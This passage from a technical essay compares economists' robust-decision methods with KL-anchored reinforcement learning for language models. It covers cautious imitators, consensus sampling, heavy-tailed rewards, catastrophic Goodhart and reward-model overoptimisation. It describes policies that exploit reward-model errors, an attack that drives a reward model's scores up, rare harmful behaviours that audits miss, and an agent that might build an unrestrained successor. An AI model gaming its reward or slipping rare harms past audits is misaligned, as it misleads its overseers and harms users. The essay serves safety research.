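Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader. Where the two models' top tokens differed, the trained model's top token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time. So the training gains depended on a small number of unremarkable token choices.

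These results concern skill at mathematics, not harmful plans, and the total divergence from the reference policy may still be large. If each of the 38 tokens went from a probability of 0.2 to near certainty, the total would be 61 nats. Averaged over an answer of about a thousand tokens, that is only 0.06 nats per token, which again makes a large change look negligible.

A commenter on LessWrong's page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposed measuring divergence at several scales, so that an answer must look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. Summarising discards detail, so a penalty on summaries would need its own, larger weight to have much effect. It would also inherit the imitator's mistakes about which summaries are normal. The contributor who opened the other discussion wanted to limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions. That proposal is closer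 to the penalties on visited states that some researchers add to the anchor.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL anchor but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks its models of the trusted person by their current weight, and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. With weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, it keeps the top two. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the person chooses the action.

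| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change lane | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | 0.3 |

If the true model is among those it keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

KL(policy‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖trusted).

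Any policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the trusted person, a link missing from the coin example. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, which restores the protection of an exact zero. In the snow example, the two models have no action in common on the first snowy day, so with α below 0.001 the imitator always asks, and one careful answer rules out the speeding driver.

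Since the probabilities sum to less than one, a policy that always acts may be unable to stay close to the reference policy. In the table they sum to 0.7, and even the closest policy that always acts is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, away. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the trained policy decline to act as well, ideally so that it can ask for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's asking probabilities have a finite sum, so requests become rare. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, and an imitator with 531,441 models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run and lost no clients. The theorem's guarantee for this set-up is much weaker, because with equal prior weights and the simulation's α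 of 10⁻¹⁴, its limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰.

The guarantee also requires α to be well below the prior weight of the true model, a weight nobody knows, and the true model to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this second assumption infeasible in many contexts. The method has no practical version for language models yet. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

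### How far the economists' minimum resembles this one

Economists do something similar when they minimise over a set Q of structured models. If a bet pays 1 when the driver brakes, a max-min decision maker with the same two models would value it at 0.5, the lowest probability of braking in the table. Asking for help resembles choosing a sure outcome. Under the caution axiom of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the decision maker chooses the sure outcome when she cannot rank an uncertain plan against it.

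The two methods differ when several actions are considered together. The economist finds the single worst model for a whole plan, so she values a bet on "change lane or accelerate" at 0.3, its probability under model A. The imitator takes a separate minimum for each action, from model B for changing lane and from model A for accelerating, and these minimums add up to only 0.2.

The two approaches also treat support in opposite ways. The economist's adversary may use any outcome that at least one structured model gives positive probability, whereas the imitator may take an action only if every model it keeps does so. Both rules are cautious, because the first makes the economist consider more dangers and the second leaves the imitator fewer options.

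A deeper difference is that Cohen and colleagues assume one of the models is right, so their remedy still requires trusting the list of estimates of the person, though no longer any single estimate. In the economists' terms, their imitator faces ambiguity but not misspecification, and it has no protective belt of unstructured models around the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest that if the best approximation on the list makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator plausibly will too, but they leave the question open.

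### Abstaining, and handing over to a mentor

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm that is close to the minimum rule and can already run on language models. It draws an answer from one of k models, chosen at random, and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it returns nothing. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the cautious imitator does. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals but weakens the protection. In the driving example, three attempts would cut the chance of no answer from 30% to 2.7%, but could make each action up to 1.39 times as likely as the minimum.

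Consensus sampling keeps the probability of any unsafe set of outputs within a fixed multiple of the safer model's, as Kalai (2025) explained for two models in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It needs one safe model and enough overlap between the models. Overlap is hard to get with long texts, since two good models can give the same paragraph very different probabilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* finds that the method relies on frequent abstention and becomes highly vulnerable when someone manipulates the unsafe models. It proposes a replacement designed to tolerate such manipulation.

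In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the anchor and use its weakness to signal when a trusted mentor should take over. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards makes it confident in familiar situations. But when something simple happens for the first time, an open-minded learner must give some weight to models in which everything goes wrong from then on, for the same reason that the driver's imitator could not rule out speeding in snow. If the agent gives this a probability h, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)h. The mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1, which must happen by the time h reaches 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% for L = 1,000.

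Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the optimising part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required. They get this caution from a single prior, and contrast it with the economists' approach of taking the minimum over several priors. The agent is impossible to compute, treats welcome surprises the same way as dangerous ones, and might build a successor without the same restraint.

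That last drawback also applies to the cautious imitator, and it drew the main objection on the LessWrong page, that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. One commenter replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. Another thought that rewards extend further than behaviour, because people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it takes steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and claim only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". To reach the cure, their agent would have to stop and ask the expert at each step that no plausible model of the expert would take, and the expert may not know the answer.

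## Checking the tails: rare outcomes with very large payoffs or losses

A plan is worth −θ · ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)] under multiplier preferences, and anchored training reaches a value of β · ln E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Both formulas contain the average of an exponential (an exponential moment), and neither gives a finite value if that average is infinite. Suppose a loss exceeds t with probability t⁻². Losses above 10t are a hundred times rarer than losses above t, but for large t, exp(10t/θ) is far more than a hundred times exp(t/θ), so the average is infinite at every θ.

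If the probability of large losses falls too slowly as the losses grow, the economist's worst case is infinitely bad. When a proxy reward has the same kind of tail for large payoffs, some policies earn unlimited reward while barely diverging from the developer's reference policy.

An exponential tail is the borderline case. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, the plan is worth θ · ln(1 − 2/θ) when θ is above 2, and minus infinity when θ is 2 or less. The value is −2.55 at θ = 5 and −4.02 at θ = 2.5. With normally distributed losses, the value is finite at every θ.

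### Infinite losses a fraction of a nat away

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) showed in *What's in a ball?* that if the reference model is heavy-tailed, any fixed budget, however small, allows some models with an infinite expected loss.

A model can be very close to the reference in KL divergence and still have an infinite expected loss. If the reference gives the loss a probability t⁻² of exceeding t, for t above 1, the expected loss is 2. A model with probability t⁻¹ instead has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats. A mixture that puts 1% weight on this heavier-tailed model and 99% on the reference also has an infinite mean, and because KL divergence is convex, it is at most 0.0031 nats from the reference. A smaller positive weight brings the mixture closer still, and the mean remains infinite.

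Whether finite KL(new‖reference) guarantees a finite expected loss depends on how fast −ln f grows with the loss, where f is the reference density. Under mild conditions, KL is finite if −ln f has a finite average under the new model. For an exponential reference, −ln f grows in proportion to the loss, so any model with finite KL has a finite expected loss. For a normal reference, it grows with the square of the loss, so finite KL also requires a finite variance. For a power law, it grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so a model can have finite KL and an infinite expected loss.

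KL therefore suits light-tailed references, though the sets around them are still large. The set around an exponential model, for example, includes many power laws with finite means. For references that are themselves power laws, Kruse and colleagues recommend polynomial divergences, which average a power α > 1 of the likelihood ratio where KL averages its logarithm. Around a reference with tail t⁻³, a polynomial divergence with α = 2 admits power laws with tails no heavier than about t⁻¹·⁵, so the worst case stays finite. A larger α excludes more heavy-tailed models.

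Neither KL nor polynomial divergence works well when the reference model is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss is normal. Lognormal models are a common default in finance and insurance, and their tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Under KL, the worst case is infinite. A polynomial divergence with α = 2 allows other lognormals with up to twice the log-variance but no power laws, even though the two families can seldom be distinguished with limited data. Kruse and colleagues built new divergences that lie between KL and polynomial divergence. The user chooses how many finite moments an alternative model must have, and the divergence allows power laws that meet this condition.

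A test of the method used the severity of solar particle storms, which matters to spacecraft designers. The reference model was a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution restricted to the worst 5% of outcomes. With KL, the worst case was infinite. Polynomial sets were then sized to give a safety margin of 10% above the expected severity. Measuring the same distance with the new divergences raised the margin by 0.1 to 34 percentage points, depending on the settings. The increase was largest when α was close to 1 and the divergence resembled KL.

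The worst-case probability of a large loss is finite even when its worst-case average size is not, but it still depends heavily on which divergence measures the distance from the reference. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derived formulas for the worst case far out in the tail. Suppose a loss has a probability of one in 100 million under the reference. Within a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the adversary can raise that probability to about 0.8%, by the bound used in the check on support. With a polynomial divergence of order 2 and a radius of 0.1, the formula from Birghila et al. gives about 0.003%.

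### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

The economist notices the problem because every plan that leaves such a loss uncapped has the same value, minus infinity, but a developer may miss it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. It proves that if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target for the proxy reward, however high, and any limit above zero on divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within that limit.

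The proof uses a simple change to the reference. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Average reward rises by about c or more, because each of these outcomes is worth more than t. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln[1/P(reward > t)],

where P is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

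Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻². Outcomes above t then average 2t, so raising their probability to 10/t adds about 20 to the mean. The last column shows the divergence needed for the same gain if the reward has an exponential tail and the same starting mean of 2.

| Threshold | Probability under the reference | New probability | KL with tail t⁻², nats | KL with exponential tail, nats |
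|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 0.0105 | 10.0 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.000002 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the same gain requires less and less divergence as the threshold rises. With the exponential tail, it requires about 10 nats at any threshold. Exponential tilting, which achieves a gain of 20 with the least divergence, still requires 7.6 nats.

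A stronger penalty does not solve this. At β = 1,000, the policy in the third row gains 20 and incurs a penalty of 0.15. A higher threshold would offset a higher β, so the anchored objective has no maximum.

A second theorem extends the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can reproduce any reweighting of whole answers by choosing each token with the matching conditional probability. The policy in the second row of the table behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. If true utility is light-tailed, so small a divergence can barely change its average. The policy then gets an enormous score with almost no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

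These theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. An answer with probability 10⁻⁸ appears only about once in 100 million samples. Kwa and colleagues expect that training at a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might still raise true utility.

They worry more about a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploit is. To make the exploit more extreme within the budget, it must either use the exploit less often or let ordinary quality fall back towards the reference. Once the exploit supplies most of the reward, letting quality fall loses much less.

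### Measured reward models

Whether any of this applies to current training depends on the tails of actual reward models' scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models from 2023–24, a small OpenAssistant model and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

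Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored only 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

Later measurements mostly agree:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the scores for a single prompt looked like a mixture of two normal distributions, with all three reward models it used. It suggests that training on preferred and rejected answers separates the scores into two clusters.
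- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition mathematics. The distributions as a whole were skewed and had several peaks, but in all nine additional cases the top 20% of scores fitted a normal tail.

A sample of 16,000 answers can show whether a smooth tail is heavy, but it easily misses a separate cluster of rare answers with extreme scores. If such answers have a total probability of one in a million, the sample has a 98% chance of containing none.

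Heavy tails can also appear during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by passing token IDs directly to it, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The Skywork score kept rising as the policy diverged from the reference model, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

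Another experiment raised ordinary rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of answers but fattens the tails. The KL-anchored policy again improved at first and then collapsed, as scored by a stronger reward model. However, raising the power also makes the anchor much weaker relative to the reward, because a score of 3 becomes 6,561 at the eighth power while β stays at 1. Neither experiment closely resembles ordinary training, but the attack shows that a reward model can look safe on typical answers and behave differently on the answers that optimisation finds.

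### Why light tails are not enough

With light tails, the anchor limits how much the proxy reward can rise. If scores under the reference are normal with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The bound also follows from the value of the anchored problem, which for normal scores is the reference mean plus σ²/(2β). So for every β, such a policy can gain at most βK + σ²/(2β), and the smallest of these limits is σ√(2K). At 0.0105 nats the gain is at most 0.145σ, whereas the power law allowed a gain of 20.

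Kwa and colleagues also prove an encouraging result about true utility. If it has no upper limit, and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Exponential tilting shows why. Write V for true utility and X for the error. The tilt is

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so true utility ends up distributed exactly as if the developer had trained on V itself at the same β. This requires the exponential moments to be finite at every β, as they are for normal variables. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, training at β = 0.5 raises the mean of each by 2. The total divergence is 4 nats, and half of it comes from raising the error, which adds nothing to true utility.

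Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They need that failure to explain why over-optimisation occurs with reward models that look light-tailed. It can fail even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true utility. In their example, V is standard normal. The error has mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in the noisy middle range, so demanding ever higher scores never brings average true utility above 1. (They give the limit as 0. It is 1, because within that range the selection favours the highest V.)

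Something similar seems to happen with real reward models. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it. The problems came from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

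Yano and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed, with a higher average for correct answers and a wider spread for incorrect ones, the pick tends to be correct when n is small. As n grows, the spread matters more than the average, and the pick eventually tends to be incorrect. For correct answers with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, their formula puts the crossover at about 260 answers.

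KL anchoring has the same weakness. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct, with scores distributed as above. Tilting multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by exp(1/β − 0.345/β²).

| β | Share of correct answers | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 66% | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 2.4 |
| 0.35 | 51% | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 8.4 |

Weakening the anchor to the reference model eventually ruins the policy, even though both tails here are as light as a normal distribution's and the reward model scores correct answers higher on average.

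El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) dropped the assumption that the gap and the goal are independent. In one of its examples, large gaps occur with poor outcomes, and optimising the measure drives the goal's value to zero. That value falls faster when the gap has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the tails alone.

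A developer who has checked the tails should also compare the spread of scores among good answers with the spread among bad ones. This requires reliably labeling a sample of answers as good or bad, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for advice.

### Capping the reward

The heavy-tail theorem does not apply when the reward is bounded. If every score lies between 0 and 10, a policy within 0.0105 nats of the reference can raise the average score by at most about 0.7, whatever the distribution of scores. Any language model with a limit on length already has a bounded reward, because it can write only finitely many texts. But a bound of 10⁶ gives no useful protection, so the cap must be low enough to keep the possible gain small.

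One way to impose a low cap is to replace the raw score with the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses this reward in a method called PAR and says the bound makes training stable.

A cap can introduce its own error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward cannot fall below −1, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than an ordinary bad day.

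Capping rewards also doesn't make high scores accurate. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale rewards between 0 and 1, and use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score near the maximum. They recommend more cautious selection in that case, because errors in the top scores can outweigh the gain from pursuing them. The reward was also bounded in the earlier examples, where a behaviour worth −10 scored +10 and became more common under anchored training.

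### How unlikely, and how bad

The proxy may also omit a harm entirely. Suppose two behaviours each have a reference probability of one in a million, and one annoys a user while the other deletes a company's records. If training raises the probability of either to one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.0059 nats. It is the same for both because the KL term depends only on the probabilities, not on the damage.

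Multiplier preferences depend on both the reference probability of an outcome and the size of its payoff or loss. The table shows how an economist with θ = 5 treats a loss with a reference probability of one in a million.

| Loss | KL for a policy that raises its probability to 0.001, nats | Economist's worst-case probability | Multiplier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0059 | 0.000007 | −0.00003 |
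| 50 | 0.0059 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 0.998 | −30.9 |

She almost ignores the loss of 10 and treats the loss of 100 as nearly certain. The change happens at a loss of about θ · ln(1/p), which is 69 here. This threshold has the same form as the ceiling on reward errors for a rare flaw. Whether such an abrupt change is reasonable depends on the θ she has chosen, but it does lead her to protect herself against rare large losses and not rare small ones.

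Anchored training has no such mechanism. If a harmful behaviour scores the same as a harmless one, tilting keeps their relative frequency the same as in the reference policy. If the harmful behaviour tends to come with something that scores well, such as finishing a task faster by skipping a backup, tilting makes it more common by a factor that depends only on the score.

A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that a policy adds little harm. The lower bound on true utility from the economists' calculation is finite only if the reference policy's harms are light-tailed. Suppose the harm from the reference policy's answers exceeds t with probability t⁻². The earlier table then applies with harm in place of reward, and a policy only 0.00015 nats from the reference can cause 20 more units of harm per answer on average. One in 100,000 of that policy's answers does at least a million units of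 harm, and a test on a few thousand answers would probably not include one.

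## Setting the strength of the anchor: detectability, tuning and whether to use one at all

The same θ can represent mild doubt in one decision and extreme doubt in another, so economists interpret it by how easily someone could distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model using the available data.

### How often would a test pick the wrong model?

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, imagine a statistician who has N observations and initially considers the reference model and the worst-case model equally likely. She picks the model that makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the average of her chance of error when the reference model is true and her chance of error when the worst-case model is true. A value of 50% means the data don't help her tell the models apart. If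 the value is near zero, she would almost certainly have detected the worst-case model by now if it were true, so there is little reason to keep guarding against it.

Suppose the observations are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and the worst-case model shifts their mean from 0 to g. An observation x then adds gx − g²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio. Over N observations the ratio has a mean of −Ng²/2 under the reference and +Ng²/2 under the worst-case model, with a standard deviation of g√N under both. The statistician errs when it lands on the wrong side of zero, which has probability

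Φ(−g√N / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for 200 observations, or 50 years of quarterly data.

| Mean shift g | KL per observation, nats | Total KL, nats | Detection error | Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 4 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 9 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Anderson and colleagues regard shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect and a shift of 0.4 as easy. In their asset-pricing model, the size of the shift, g, is also the extra return per unit of risk that investors demand because they doubt their model. The total return per unit of risk is estimated at about 0.25 a quarter, far more than ordinary risk aversion explains. Doubts that the data could not settle would account for a substantial part of the gap, but not all.

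To choose θ, an economist solves the problem for a trial value, computes the detection error of the resulting worst-case model, and then adjusts θ. In the earlier inflation example, θ = 10 gave the shock a mean of 0.3 points a year. With 50 years of data the detection error is 14%, and an economist who wanted 20% would raise θ to 12.6. If inflation did twice as much damage, θ = 10 would give a mean of 0.6 and an error of 1.7%, and she would have to double θ to return to 14%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that θ should vary with the environment if it represents doubt about the model, but not if it represents risk aversion. A KL budget in nats needs less adjustment, because with normally distributed shocks the error depends only on the total KL.

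In more complex models the error is hard to compute, so they use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. For any α between 0 and 1, the error with N independent observations is at most ½ · [Σ p^α · q^(1−α)]^N. Chernoff entropy, the largest value of −ln Σ p^α · q^(1−α) over α, is the rate at which the tightest of these bounds shrinks as N grows. For the normal shift it is g²/8, a quarter of the KL. Unlike KL, it does not depend on the order of the two models.

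Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, convert this rate into a half-life, the number of extra observations that halves the chance of a mistake. It equals ln 2 divided by the Chernoff entropy, or about 555 observations for a shift of 0.1. In their example of an investor who worries about long-run consumption growth, the half-life for telling the worst-case model from the baseline ranges from 60 to 289 quarters across the four settings they report. They warn that comparing only two models understates the difficulty, since a real decision maker must distinguish among many.

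A worst-case model can pass this test and still be absurd, so Hansen and Sargent also apply Good's check and look at the model itself. Their investor fears that weak growth will persist and strong growth will fade. An earlier version of the paper, *Prices of Macroeconomic Uncertainties with Tenuous Beliefs* (Hansen and Sargent, 2017), points out that this worst case is nonlinear even though every structured model behind it is linear, and that checking its plausibility would mean asking whether anyone believes such dynamics. Someone who doesn't believe them should change θ or the structured models, whatever the detection error.

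### Tuning β against a separate judge

AI developers mostly set β by training with several values, scoring the answers with human raters or a separate reward model, and keeping the value that does best. If the raters or the separate model share the training reward's errors, this method will select too weak an anchor.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mapped what such tuning finds. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxies on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, the "gold" reward. With d for the square root of KL(policy‖initial policy), and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold reward followed

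d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling and d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The formula for best-of-n, chosen with data up to about 6 nats, correctly predicted results at 10 nats.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so the penalty only determined where on the gold-reward curve a run ended up, much as stopping early would. If that holds generally, a developer can save a policy at several points in one unpenalised run and pick the best, instead of training once for each β. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the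 same improvement, so a good KL budget for one method is a poor guide to the other.

Later work extended the curve and explained part of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, and the formula described their win rates well. Neither study gave a simple rule for how the best budget depends on the amount of preference data.

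Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons. These involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p suits any given prompt, and the developer knows nothing specific about the rest. Even perfect use of the data therefore amounts to picking the best of about 2pM answers, which limits the gain to

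σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more divergence cannot help. Doubling the data raises the useful budget by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The experiments testing the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans, three smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew in line with √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, against 72% to 80% for √M. Plain ln M did almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and exact tilting, not reinforcement learning. Nobody knows p for a real data set, so the law is better for adjusting a budget as the data grow than for setting one from scratch. It also leaves out the fall after the peak, because the theory treats the proxy as the best possible estimate given the data, which makes extra divergence useless but harmless.

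The adaptive controller of Ziegler and colleagues raises or lowers β to hold KL at a target, but it still needs tuning because someone has to choose the target. Another practice is to update the reference during training. ProRL, for example, periodically resets it to a recent copy of the policy.

A reset weakens the anchor more than the logs suggest. If training converges before each reset and the rewards stay fixed, every round tilts the policy again by exp(r/β), so m rounds amount to a single anchor to the original with a weight of β/m. Take the behaviour with reference probability 0.05 and a score of 10, at β = 5:

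| Round | Probability of the behaviour | KL from the current reference, nats | KL from the original reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 2.68 |

Developers who reset the reference should keep measuring the distance from the original as well.

### The economists' test applied to a policy

The detection test also works for policies. Suppose an auditor has transcripts of n episodes and wants to know whether the trained policy or the reference policy produced them. If the test must detect the trained policy a fixed share of the time, then by Stein's lemma the lowest possible false-alarm rate falls roughly as exp(−n · KL(policy‖reference policy)). A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires about ln(100)/KL, or 4.6/KL, episodes, where KL is the divergence per episode.

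| KL per episode, nats | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 920 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 |

The lemma is a large-sample result, so these figures are rough. In the normal case, a test using 920 episodes at 0.005 nats would detect the policy about three times in four.

Economists treat distortions that are hard to detect as a danger and choose plans that survive them. In AI training, a tight anchor based on the same calculation permits such changes and penalises conspicuous ones. At 0.005 nats per episode, the bound from the check on support allows training to raise the rate of a behaviour from one in a million to about 870 in a million. A sample of 200 transcripts would have only a 16% chance of containing a case, but a million users would encounter hundreds. Gao and colleagues note more generally that very small but well-targeted changes could alter behaviour substantially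 within a small KL budget.

Tightening the anchor until nobody could tell the policies apart over a million episodes would limit their divergence to about a millionth of a nat per episode. This would leave no room for the improvement that training is meant to produce, and developers want some changes to be easy to see.

The economists' question makes more sense for the reward, because the reward is what the developer doubts. Reward models usually assume that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose the reward model gives a certain style of false proof the same score as ordinary answers, although its true reward is one point lower. The model then predicts that raters choose the false proof over an ordinary answer half the time, but they choose it 27% of the time. If only ten training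 comparisons involve this style, a test of which reward is right gives the wrong answer 22% of the time, about as often as in the first row of the economists' table. With a hundred comparisons, it is wrong about 1% of the time.

This suggests a way to set β. Let δ be the largest overestimate that the comparisons could easily have missed, and p the reference probability of the style. By the rule of thumb for rare flaws, the flawed answers stay in the minority if

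β > δ / ln(1/p).

For δ = 1 and p of one in a million, β must exceed 0.072, and it must be about 0.11 to keep the flaw below 1% of answers. But the rule needs an upper limit on δ. If a style appears in no comparison, the data don't limit δ, so only a cap on the reward can.

### Training without an anchor

When a program can check the answers, the reward has fewer errors for the anchor to guard against. Two prominent open projects of 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero (Hu and colleagues) and DAPO (Yu and colleagues), trained models on such tasks without a KL term. ProRL kept one, and Lambert says most training from human feedback still does too.

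The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning. *SAGE* (2026) describes the penalised update as stable but poor at exploration, because it multiplies the reference's probabilities and so leaves rare lines of reasoning rare. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a penalty on the whole policy, in either order, keeps the best attainable success rate below what the reward alone would allow. How much this matters depends on β and on the difficulty of the problem. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the optimal success rates are:

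| Success rate of the reference | With KL(policy‖reference) | With KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 2% | 90% |

The usual order costs almost nothing on easy problems and nearly everything on the hardest. At β = 0.01 its cost disappears from every row, so a developer who wants to keep an anchor can often just weaken it. (The right-hand column assumes that training finds the optimum, which is unlikely if the policy almost never produces a correct answer to learn from.)

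Dropping the KL term also does less harm than one might expect. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning that rewarded success, without a KL term, with supervised training on worked examples. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their older skills, while the supervised ones lost many.

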